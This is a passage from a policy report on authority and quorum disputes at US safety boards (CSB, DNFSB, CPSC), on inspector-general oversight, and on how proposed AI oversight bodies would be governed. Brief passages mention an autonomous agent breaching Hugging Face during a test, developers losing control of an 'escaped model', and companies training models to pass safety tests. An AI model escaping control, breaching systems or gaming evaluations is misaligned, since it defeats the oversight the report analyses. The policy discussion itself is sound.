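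Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior officials, including the board's power to demand information from the Secretary of Energy, according to the DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025). The quorum clause has no provision on whether a delegation made during the substitute year remains valid after that year ends, so the Energy Department might dispute a demand that staff issue now.

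The staff, under the executive director, still inspect the sites. But the board can no longer issue a formal recommendation, which the department may reject but has to answer publicly. The loss of this power matters at Los Alamos, where the department is preparing a plutonium building to make 30 nuclear weapon cores a year by 2030. Eight days before Summers left, the board sent the department a review of the building's safety analysis. Shetty (2025) reports in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that the board found some of the safety measures "depend on assumptions that cannot be technically verified". The board advised the department to consider prioritizing safety work it had delayed. If the department ignores that advice, the board now has no stronger step to take.

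The department has also restricted what the board can see. In summer 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the board could not get unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). A campaign appeal published by nuclear-news, *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), says the restrictions also affect the inspectors stationed at the sites.

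The department might have refused a full board too, but a full board could have voted, as the statute allows, to issue subpoenas, which the courts can enforce. A lone member would first have to show that she can act for the board.

### Dismissals at the Consumer Product Safety Commission

In May 2025 President Trump fired the three Democrats who held a majority of the five seats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates dangerous household products. Peter Feldman, a Republican, had become acting chairman in January, and the Democrats had objected to his plan to bring in staff from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A district court reinstated the three in June, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals take effect while the case continued.

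Majority rule at least allowed CSB members to wait for a chair to leave. At the CPSC, the president ended the dispute by removing the members in the majority, a year before *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed that he could remove members of a similar commission.

Feldman and the other Republican, Douglas Dziak, were then the only commissioners. By law, the CPSC needs three members for a quorum, but two are enough for up to six months. In August 2025, within that six-month period, the two issued three directives delegating nearly all of the agency's authority to the chairman, according to Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?*. Feldman wrote that this would avoid disrupting the agency's safety work. Dziak then left, and Feldman ran the CPSC alone for most of a year.

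The six-month limit suggests that Congress was willing to let two commissioners run the agency only briefly. The two commissioners delegated their authority before the time ran out, which allowed one commissioner to run the agency for longer. It is less clear how much he could do alone. A note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026), says that without a quorum the commission could not advance rules, vote on enforcement or issue guidance.

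The Senate restored the quorum in 2026 by confirming Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze. On 10 November Trump nominated Feldman as permanent chairman, with a new seven-year term as commissioner. Sessions and Lorenze can now outvote him, but they may not always be willing to, because Trump nominated them both and Lorenze was the agency's executive director while Feldman was acting chairman.

The table shows what each agency's rules allow as members leave.

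| Members in office | CSB | DNFSB | CPSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Quorum | Quorum | Quorum |
| Two | Quorum; a tie means no action | No quorum; the chair can act with the other member for up to a year | Quorum for six months |
| One | Can approve the budget but not reports or recommendations | Can hold hearings but not make formal recommendations | No quorum; Feldman relied on earlier delegations |

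### What Congress can still do

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot protect a regulator's members from dismissal, but it can decide what the remaining members may do. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work.

A fixed quorum stops a president from running an agency through one loyal member. It also gives the Senate some influence, because senators can keep an agency below its quorum by refusing to confirm nominees. The harm from losing a quorum depends on who needs the agency to act. A company cannot build a commercial reactor without a licence from the NRC, so a president who wants more reactors has a reason to keep enough commissioners in office. The Energy Department can build and run its weapons plants without the DNFSB's approval, so a president who wants faster production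 loses little if that board lacks a quorum. A fixed quorum therefore protects a licensing agency better than an advisory one.

The president's party can normally hold three of a board's five seats, so a supermajority rule requiring four votes would make it win over at least one other member. But two vacancies would then leave the board unable to decide anything. If Congress instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the president could dismiss the two members outside the party, and the remaining three could decide by themselves.

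Congress could limit the four-vote rule to decisions that remove a protection, such as repealing a safety rule or cancelling an order that divides power between the chair and the members. A deadlock would then leave the protection in place. Some outdated rules would also stay in force, but that seems a smaller risk than letting a depleted board repeal good ones.

Holdover rules let members stay after their terms expire, for up to a year at the CPSC. That may be too short. Summers said that he and Lee had each waited about two years between first hearing from the White House and being confirmed (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Congress could at least correct the DNFSB's rule so that a member can stay whenever the board would otherwise have fewer than three members.

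A holdover rule would not have prevented most of the vacancies described here. Kulinowski, Lemos, Sandoval and Connery all resigned or retired, and the rule cannot keep someone whom the president has fired. It can also make presidents and senators feel less urgency about finding a successor.

Congress has tried to speed up nominations to the DNFSB, evidently with little effect. When a member's term expires, the president has 180 days to nominate a successor or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and must explain again at least every 90 days after that. In November 2025, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) found that the Senate had received no nominations. A year later, the White House had still not nominated enough people, according to the Arms Control Association's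 *Virtual Briefing* (2026).

Automatic delegation would establish in advance who acts when the board loses its quorum. If the power goes to the chair, the agency keeps working, but a president who likes the chair has a strong incentive to leave the other seats empty. Delegation to the staff is safer if the list of powers is short. Career officials could continue inspections, demand information and publish what they find, while rules, formal recommendations and changes to the division of power waited for a quorum. But some urgent recommendations would have to wait too, possibly for years.

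That still seems the best of these arrangements for an investigative board, because evidence can disappear while seats are empty, but recommendations can be made later. Congress would need to write the list into the statute and bar a lone chair from dismissing the officials who hold the powers. If the CSB has no members after February 2027, its investigators could then at least publish the facts they have established about the deaths at Longview.

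## Can an inspector general repair a divided board?

An inspector general needs no quorum, so neither vacancies nor disputes among board members can stop him from investigating an agency. He can read its records, question its staff and report his findings to Congress. If this oversight could keep a board in order, it would matter less that the CSB's statute is vague about who holds which powers. The CSB has had an inspector general since fiscal year 2001, and several have examined its disputes, so its record is a good test of whether such oversight is enough.

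### What the job allows

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes inspectors general as independent, nonpartisan officials who try to prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the head of an agency has "general supervision" of its inspector general but may not stop an audit or investigation. At the EPA and the NRC, only the president can remove the inspector general, and must tell Congress why.

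Most complaints at the NRC come from its own employees, according to *The IG at the NRC*, a staff guide from the agency's Office of the Inspector General. Investigators collect documents and interview witnesses. If an employee refuses an interview, a supervisor can order him to attend and discipline him if he disobeys. The office refers evidence of a crime to the Justice Department and other misconduct to the agency's managers, who have 90 days to report what they have done about it.

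This procedure works less well against a chair, who has no supervisor inside the agency. Katherine Lemos, for example, did not give the EPA Office of Inspector General an interview for its 2022 review, despite repeated requests.

An inspector general can subpoena documents from outside the federal government but depends on the agency's broad duty to hand over those inside it. The U.S. Code's *Authority of Inspector General* gives inspectors general timely access to all their agency's relevant records "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless Congress has passed a law that expressly limits their access.

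An inspector general has no power to run the agency's programmes or to discipline anyone outside his own office. He "merely reports and recommends", according to the Department of Justice's *Application of the Appointments Clause to a Statutory Provision* (2006), and the agency's head decides what to do. He can give an opinion on whether a chair or a majority has the better legal claim, but he cannot make the staff act on it. In 2022 the inspector general agreed that the CSB's majority was entitled to rewrite Board Order 28, but the new order was already in force because Lemos had left.

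### Three ways to supply an inspector general

Until April 1989 the NRC relied on an internal Office of Inspector and Auditor. Under the 1980 reorganisation plan, the chair chose the office's head with the commission's approval, and the head reported to the whole commission. GAO's J. Dexter Peach had expected the commissioners to use the internal auditor to check on the chair.

Amendments to the Inspector General Act in 1988 replaced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's internal auditor with an inspector general whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. This is a clear improvement, because the people he investigates can no longer dismiss him. But he reports to the chair alone, whereas the auditor reported to all five commissioners. The U.S. Code's *Special provisions concerning the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* lets the chair delegate this supervision to another commissioner, but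 not to the staff.

Gregory Jaczko was Hubert Bell's nominal supervisor when Bell investigated him, but this does not seem to have held Bell back. Bell had been inspector general since 1996, under several chairs, and Jaczko could not remove him. According to the NRC's guide, the other commissioners also get copies of investigative reports, so a chair cannot easily withhold one.

The two small boards share inspectors general with larger agencies. The DNFSB uses the NRC's. The CSB had none when it opened in 1998, because the Inspector General Act did not list it. The heads of unlisted bodies only had to report each year whether they had a comparable office and, if not, how they arranged for audits. Congress made the inspector general of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible for the CSB for fiscal year 2001. It gave that role to the EPA's inspector general for fiscal year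 2004, after FEMA had become part of the Department of Homeland Security.

In 2006 the CSB asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) whether this arrangement was constitutional. Congress may create an office but may not choose who fills it, and here it had given one post to the holder of another. Kevin Marshall, who wrote OLC's answer, concluded that Congress had only added duties to an existing office, which it may do if the new duties are "germane" to the old ones. He relied mainly on an 1893 Supreme Court case in which Congress had put two military engineers on a commission to buy land for a park in Washington. The Court held that they needed no new appointment because the work was close enough to what they already did.

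Marshall found the CSB's case similar. The same act defined both sets of duties, the two agencies did related work, and the extra work was small. The EPA's inspector general had received little additional staff and no separate office for the CSB. That helped the legal argument, but it also meant nobody in the inspector general's office had to work on the CSB full time. A separate inspector general would have been hard to justify for an agency with about 40 employees and a $9.2 million budget.

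The CSB's statute also says that the EPA may not supervise it. Marshall answered that auditing an agency is different from directing its work. He added that the inspector general would have "two distinct masters" and would answer to the CSB's board, not the head of the EPA, on CSB matters.

Marshall did not say who would act for the board if its members disagreed. At the NRC, the law gives that role to the chair. Arthur Elkins, the EPA's inspector general from 2010 to 2018, treated the CSB's chair as its head and sent demands to him. But it was unclear who ran the CSB, and therefore who should answer its inspector general.

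### The records the CSB withheld

In September 2012 a CSB employee complained that an official at the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, had told a CSB official which employees had filed confidential complaints. The FBI and Elkins's office investigated, but the Justice Department declined to prosecute. In February 2013 Elkins received a second complaint, alleging that CSB officials were using private email accounts for government business.

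Rafael Moure-Eraso, the chair, and Richard Loeb, his general counsel, gave interviews that March. In May, Elkins's office asked for the emails three times. A private lawyer hired by the CSB sent some of them, a number heavily redacted, and withheld others, citing attorney-client privilege. On 27 August the CSB acknowledged that it had the documents. Two days later Moure-Eraso refused to hand them over.

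He argued that if the CSB gave the emails to Elkins, it would lose the right to withhold them from people with legal claims against it. PEER, the advocacy group that later criticised Lemos's spending, pointed out that a former White House ethics lawyer had given the CSB the same advice. The worry had some basis, since the emails might have revealed the agency's legal strategy. But in *Lack of cooperation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Elkins (2014) told the House that the advice was wrong and that the Inspector General Act made no exception for privileged documents anyway. The law's current wording supports him even more clearly.

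On 5 September 2013 Elkins used the strongest measure available to him, a "Seven Day Letter". An inspector general sends one about a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, and the agency's head must forward it to Congress within seven days. The CSB forwarded the letter but still withheld the emails. Congress has no deadline for acting on such a letter, and the House Oversight Committee did not hold its hearing until June 2014. Elkins told the committee that the letter was "without teeth" unless Congress followed up.

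The committee directed the CSB to produce the emails. After the hearing, Elkins's office complained that little had changed and gave Moure-Eraso five more days, according to The Hill's *Chemical board still not cooperating, investigator says*. The CSB then supplied some of the emails. In August 2014 the office asked Moure-Eraso, Loeb and the managing director, Daniel Horowitz, to confirm in writing that they had handed over everything. *The EPA OIG's Oversight of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation* (Sullivan, 2015) reports that none of them had done so by March 2015.

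### What the emails revealed

Elkins (2015), in *Chemical Safety and Hazard Board*, reported to President Obama that all three men had used private accounts for CSB business and had not preserved the messages as official records. He concluded that they had deliberately broken the Federal Records Act to keep some business off the agency's systems, but he found no basis for a criminal case.

The board's divisions help explain why they used private email. Moure-Eraso told investigators that he mostly used his Gmail account to get Loeb's advice on hostile messages from the other members. He did not trust someone in the general counsel's office who he thought could read the agency's email. Loeb confirmed that he had recommended Gmail, but said he did so because Moure-Eraso had been using a university account and Gmail seemed better than another employer's system.

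In July 2014 Loeb told Elkins's lawyer that after the March 2013 interviews he had advised the others to stop using private accounts. But on 21 August 2013 Moure-Eraso had sent Loeb and Horowitz a private email about CSB business, namely criticism of the agency and what Mark Griffon, another board member, would think of it. Sullivan, who ran investigations for Elkins, said that because of such inconsistencies he could not be confident that the CSB had produced everything.

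The table shows how long the main steps took.

| Step by the inspector general | Result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the complaint about private email, February 2013 | Completes his report, January 2015 | 23 months |
| Sends the Seven Day Letter, 5 September 2013 | House hearing, 19 June 2014 | More than nine months |
| Sends his report to the president, 22 January 2015 | Moure-Eraso leaves, 26 March 2015 | Nine weeks |

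Elkins sent the report to the president because nobody else could discipline a chair. Reuters' *Head of U.S. Chemical Safety Board resigns* (2015) quotes an official as saying that the White House "asked for and received" Moure-Eraso's resignation. The emails were only part of the reason. Members of Congress had also accused him of mismanagement and hostility towards his staff, and 14 of them had written a letter on 18 March.

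The Seven Day Letter's one larger effect was to prompt an inquiry by the House Oversight Committee. The committee began by asking why the CSB had withheld the emails, then interviewed ten current and former employees about how the agency worked. Much of what the public knows about the chair's disregard for Board Order 28 comes from those interviews. Elkins could not settle the dispute over that order, but he got the attention of people who could put pressure on the chair.

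### Auditing rules that the chair disputes

Auditors compare what an agency does with the rules it is supposed to follow, which is difficult when its leaders disagree about the rules. Elkins's auditors found that the CSB had made more than $1.9 million in purchases without the board's approval, although Board Order 28 required a vote on anything above $50,000. They then began a wider audit of whether the CSB obeyed its own orders, and were still working on it when the board voted in January 2015 to cancel 18 of them.

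The inspector general also had trouble getting the CSB to act on advice it had already received. In a 2013 audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2013) recommended that the CSB set up a system for following up audit recommendations. The CSB disagreed. By March 2015 five audit reports with 23 recommendations still had open or disputed items:

- The CSB had completed seven recommendations.
- It had accepted 11 others but had not finished carrying them out.
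- It disputed the remaining five and had no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

Sullivan told Congress that it was not his office's job "to decide how the CSB conducts its business". That limit is sensible, because an inspector general who ran the agency would soon be auditing his own decisions.

### The same warnings from 2018 to 2026

Each inspector general must issue a yearly statement of an agency's most serious management problems. The statements on the CSB show which of its problems lasted longest. The table covers the problems that concern the board itself, along with the 2022 special review.

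| Date | Problem | Who could fix it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Chair could not hold members accountable | Members, by writing a policy; Congress, by changing the law | Members reported no new incidents by December 2018; the law stayed the same |
| May 2019 | Members' duties still undefined | Members | Lemos rewrote the rules alone in 2021; two new members replaced them in 2022 |
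| May 2019 | All three members' terms would end by August 2020 | President and Senate | One member left by May 2020 |
| November 2021 | Difficulty filling seats | President and Senate | Two members joined in February 2022 |
| September 2022 | Dispute over the chair's powers | Members | The dispute had ended when Lemos left in July |
| Fiscal year 2025 | Three of five seats filled | President and Senate | One member left in July 2025 |
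| May 2026 | Two of five seats filled | President and Senate | Both terms end in February 2027 |

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2019 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* (2019) warned that the board could shrink to one member by February 2020 unless the president acted soon. Auditors calculated that the three members then in office had waited an average of 10.5 months between nomination and confirmation. They also found that the CSB's regulation did not make clear whether one member could form a quorum. A year later, Lemos was relying on that regulation to run the agency by herself.

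The chairmen of the House and Senate committees responsible for the CSB had also written to the White House, in August and October 2018, to ask it to fill the empty seats. The CSB's acting leader met the White House personnel office in February 2019, but the agency did not expect anyone to consult it before choosing nominees. The inspector general wrote that the necessary actions were "outside the control of the CSB", which has remained true every year since.

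The inspector general's advice on authority was less consistent. In 2018 and 2019 the office suggested asking Congress to give the chair power over the other members. In 2022 Sean O'Donnell, by then inspector general, found that the members had acted lawfully when they removed the power to reprimand them that Lemos had written into the rules. The two positions are compatible, since one concerned what the law should be and the other what it allowed, but they did not settle who should run the CSB.

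Most of the problems that improved were ones that someone at the agency or in Congress already wanted to solve. The list included a threat to the CSB's funding in 2018 but not in 2019, after both parties in Congress had supported the agency. Members and staff thought better communication had ended improper contact with outsiders.

The 2022 review suggested steps such as filling key posts and writing down the procedure for reviewing reports, but made no formal recommendations. The remaining members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, welcomed the review and said they were already hiring investigators and had shortened the review process, according to Safety+Health's *EPA Inspector General report points out problems at Chemical Safety Board*. They had also decided to resume publishing early factual updates on investigations, which the agency had stopped under Lemos.

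The EPA Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Management Challenges* lists staff shortages and ethics. The CSB was 21 percent short of its authorised staff in June 2024, and eight of ten recommendations on its ethics programme were still open. The 2026 list includes neither problem.

Information security has been slower to improve, even though fixing it does not require a presidential nomination. The CSB has written security policies but does not follow them consistently, which put it at the second level of the government's rating scale in both 2024 and 2025. The White House budget office considers the fourth level effective. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) notes that the post of chief information officer was empty for a time from August 2021 and had been vacant again since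 June 2025. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's Compliance* (2026), the agency has agreed on fixes but has not finished making them.

### Where the weakness lay

There are four possible reasons why extensive auditing did little to repair the board. The inspector general may have had too little power, been too far from the agency, or reported too late, or Congress and the president may have failed to act on what he told them.

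The emails were delayed partly because Elkins could not make the CSB hand them over. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring an agency to send any refusal of an inspector general's request to all its board members, and by letting a majority of them release the records. In September 2013 Griffon and Beth Rosenberg outnumbered Moure-Eraso and had little reason to protect him. Under this rule, they could have voted to release the documents that the CSB admitted it had, though they could not have searched his private account.

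The inspector general's distance from the agency probably mattered less. Elkins described his office's work on the CSB as minimal. In June 2014 it consisted of one investigation and six current or planned audits, five of them required by Congress. A full-time inspector general might have looked at the board's disputes earlier. But Bell worked inside the NRC, and his report on Yucca Mountain did not restart the review that Jaczko had stopped. The DNFSB also uses another agency's inspector general, yet its board delegated powers to its executive director within months of his 2023 report, after failing to do so for four years.

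Late reporting was a more serious weakness. O'Donnell opened his review of the CSB six days after Lemos announced her resignation and published it almost seven weeks after she left. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Top Management Challenges for EPA and CSB* lists no statement on the CSB between July 2020 and November 2021. Lemos was the board's only member throughout that period and rewrote Board Order 28 in the middle of it. Agencies can also cause delays. Elkins's office planned to start an audit of CSB contracts in June 2013 but postponed it twice at the CSB's request, until February 2014.

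The failure of Congress and the president to act best explains the board's troubles. Elkins's letter achieved little for nine months, until a House committee took it up. His report would not have removed Moure-Eraso if the White House had ignored it. The warnings about empty seats were early, clear and public, but no inspector general could have filled the seats, however good his audits. A clearer statute would have helped more with the disputes over authority, because employees would have known whose instructions to follow without waiting for an investigation.

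### Oversight since January 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including O'Donnell at the EPA. Nicole Murley, the deputy inspector general there, signed the May 2026 CSB statement while performing the inspector general's duties. The NRC's inspector general still covers the DNFSB.

An official filling in as inspector general has less standing to confront a chair, or the White House, than one the Senate has confirmed. Murley, a deputy in charge, still wrote that the empty seats might prevent the CSB from achieving its mission and that a lone member would have nobody to check his or her decisions. Another deputy, Charles Sheehan, was in charge earlier and signed the CSB statement of 2019.

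The dismissals matter more now that the president can probably remove a regulator's members too. When Moure-Eraso defied Elkins, Elkins could take the case to a president who had no evident interest in protecting the chair. A president who wants the chair to ignore the other members could dismiss both the members who object and the inspector general who reports the chair's conduct. The law would still require him to tell Congress why he had removed the inspector general, but Congress would have to decide whether to act.

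## Who would hold authority in the AI oversight bodies proposed so far

Most of the AI oversight bodies that American lawmakers have proposed have no board, so a chair and the other members could not fall out. The usual design puts one official inside an existing government department and leaves much of the technical checking to private organisations. That creates room for other disputes, such as one between the head of the department and the official below. Five questions help to compare the designs:

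- Who appoints the head?
- Who makes the decisions?
- Who directs the staff?
- Who may see companies' information?
- Who audits the body?

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The nearest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which President Biden ordered created in 2021 after hackers got into government networks through software made by SolarWinds. It reviewed serious cyber incidents and recommended changes, much as the NTSB does for transport accidents. According to *Future-proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Hamin, Herr and colleagues, 2024), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, seven members came from government bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, and seven from companies such as Google and Verizon. All kept their ordinary jobs, and the board had only a few full-time employees.

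The Secretary of Homeland Security chose the Cyber Safety Review Board's chair from among its members. The president or the secretary could propose an incident for review. The board formally decided which incidents to take up, but in practice its superiors chose the first one. Biden's order had told the board to start with SolarWinds, but Rob Silvers, a senior Homeland Security official, said the White House and the department had together decided that Log4j, a flaw in widely used software, was a better use of the board's time. Some commentators suspected that a SolarWinds review would have embarrassed the government. Others doubted that a board without subpoena power could have carried one out.

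The board's reports went first to the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, then to the secretary and the president, and then to the public. CISA helps other agencies protect their networks, so the board might have to criticise the agency that passed on its reports. The industry members also had conflicts of interest, and some members withdrew when the board began to review a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud service. Department lawyers checked members' financial interests, but the department did not publish the criteria they used.

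The Cyber Safety Review Board ended in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members by memorandum. They were still investigating Salt Typhoon, a breach of American telephone companies. Congress had never written the board into law, so the department did not need Congress's consent.

A year earlier, Hamin and colleagues had proposed a statute for the board. Half the members would be full-time and half would be part-time members from industry. The president would appoint a full-time member as chair, who would have a tie-breaking vote. The full-time members could then outvote the industry members if they all agreed, and the board would still have people with up-to-date technical knowledge. It would also get more investigators, the power to subpoena companies that refused to cooperate, and a right to an answer from federal agencies within 90 days.

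Under this plan, the board would stay in the Department of Homeland Security at first, because a new independent agency is hard to staff and equip. The board would become independent later, as the NTSB did. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation but often had to investigate the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the same department.

The proposal deals better with outside pressure than with authority inside the board. It would let the board, not the secretary, decide when to bring in outside experts. But Hamin and colleagues' plans for members and staff do not specify whether the new investigators would answer to the chair or to the whole board, and the CSB's statute has the same gap.

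### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) to oversee developers of the most powerful AI models. The bill covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

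A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive reports of safety incidents and license private "independent verification organizations". Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

Only the Secretary of Commerce would hold the strongest power, which is to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. A developer could ask for a hearing on a provisional order, but the Secretary would also decide the outcome. Courts could not review the order until the Secretary had made it final,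 except on constitutional claims.

The bill puts some limits on the Secretary. A final order needs written reasons, and committees in Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who disagreed with the Secretary could not issue the order himself but could dismiss the Secretary and appoint someone who would.

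The FRONTIER Act does not ensure that the Secretary gets the information needed to use this power. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer that loses control of a model has the same deadline but reports to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass the report on. If a developer too small to need a verifier reports an escaped model, the Under Secretary might think the danger minor and tell nobody. The Secretary, who alone could order a shutdown, might then first learn of it from the press. Sending every incident report to both officials at once would solve this problem.

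The rules on verifiers' reports are better. A verifier must send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot tone it down first. Verifiers have a right of access to unredacted records and to the developer's staff and systems, and must describe any important limits on that access. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General can see the full report and the material behind it.

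The drafting is less clear about the Under Secretary's access to the yearly compliance audits that a wider group of developers must commission. One clause allows access only to a redacted report, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

### An office created in one line

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint this official, whereas the president nominates and the Senate confirms every other under secretary in the department. The bill provides no budget, no special authority to hire experts and very little power to charge fees. The Under Secretary would still have to issue the main rules within 180 days.

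An earlier draft from June 2026 gave the office more support. It put most of these duties in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing government centre that tests AI, under a director whom the Secretary would appoint. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. The LessWrong post expresses doubt that a new office would work better than CAISI, but also little confidence in CAISI.

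The July text also sets no term for the Under Secretary and no limit on dismissal. It does not specify who directs the staff or whether the Secretary may overrule the Under Secretary's licensing decisions. In an ordinary department the Secretary would do the first and could do the second, but the bill names the Under Secretary as the official who grants licences. A Secretary who wanted to save a favoured verifier's licence could therefore start a dispute much like those at the CSB, though the Secretary could probably end it by dismissing the Under Secretary.

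The bill also does not give the office its own inspector general, so the Commerce Department's would presumably cover it. GAO would report each year on the market for verifiers and the verifiers' independence from the AI industry, but Congress could not judge from those reports whether the Under Secretary was doing a good job.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that private specialists bring expertise, capacity and competition, so the Commerce Department would only need to set the licensing criteria and intervene when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection is strongest for tests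 of cyber and biological weapons, where the most useful comparison may be with classified information.

Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA review models before release. The NSA would normally have 30 days for each review, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model. The reviews would give the NSA, an intelligence agency, access to the companies' most sensitive information.

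The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to slow or shut down a system after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. The FRONTIER Act does cover models that a company uses only internally.

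A fourth bill, in a version from the House Science Committee (2026), would have the Secretary of Commerce set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation through an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. If Congress passed this version and the FRONTIER Act unchanged, two under secretaries in the department would have AI security duties, and their staffs would need to know which one was in charge.

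Congress had passed none of these bills by the end of November 2026. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Under Secretary's office could therefore still change. Obernolte hopes the House will pass an AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill described there would set up CAISI with $100 million a year, as the June draft did, so it does not match the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January.

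Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that the party had not settled which committees would handle AI. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects both parties to be interested in rules for frontier models, but with a Republican in the White House, the firm cannot say what will pass or when.

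### A body that the industry pays for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules for those firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Bloomberg then reported that the White House was reviewing a version of Hassabis's proposal, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved.

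Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed the reasons for this model on the podcast *Lawfare Daily*. Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the government's standards agency, NIST, said that industry could act faster than a government body, while government oversight would keep the industry from regulating itself entirely. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the model suited an administration that prefers to work through industry. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed something closer to the FAA, which would need a larger bureaucracy, and OpenAI's had proposed something closer to the international control of nuclear technology.

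In August, it was unclear how authority would work inside the new body. Duffy did not know how Bessent's version was connected to Hassabis's. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, said that none of the leading proposals described the features a body would need to be credible and independent.

An AI oversight body could copy FINRA, whose board hires a chief executive to run the staff and has more public members than industry members. The board could then dismiss a chief executive who ignored the majority, whereas the CSB's members cannot dismiss their chair. But FINRA has thousands of member firms, and an AI body might get most of its money from five or six. Any one of them could seriously damage the body by refusing to pay or cooperate, unless the law required firms to do both.

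The podcast's guests had other doubts. Nguyen expected the first security crisis to destroy any body that had not planned a role for the intelligence agencies. In an earlier article, the guests had warned of the opposite danger, that the body could become a "bespoke intelligence community subsidiary". Duffy thought allied countries would be reluctant to trust standards that only the American government and American companies had shaped.

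Tabassi worried mainly about measurement. Drug regulators could rely on established clinical trial methods, but an AI body would have to invent its tests while using them. Companies would train their models to pass, and the public would assume that any model that passed was safe. This serious objection applies equally to the FRONTIER Act, under which each verifier proposes its own methods and the Under Secretary must judge whether they are adequate.

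### New York and California

New York has already passed a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It puts an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The governor appoints the department's superintendent with the state senate's consent. An office in an established regulator can use that regulator's lawyers and experience of examining companies, but the superintendent has to divide their attention between AI, banking and insurance.

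Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If a developer breaks the law, the attorney general can sue. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately, so a superintendent who wanted to protect a company could not stop the case. The superintendent could still make a case harder to bring by being slow to share the office's information.

Two California bills rely on private certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which would also take complaints about them. Each private body would direct its own staff under outside supervision by the attorney general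 or the agency, and neither version would create a regulator with its own head.

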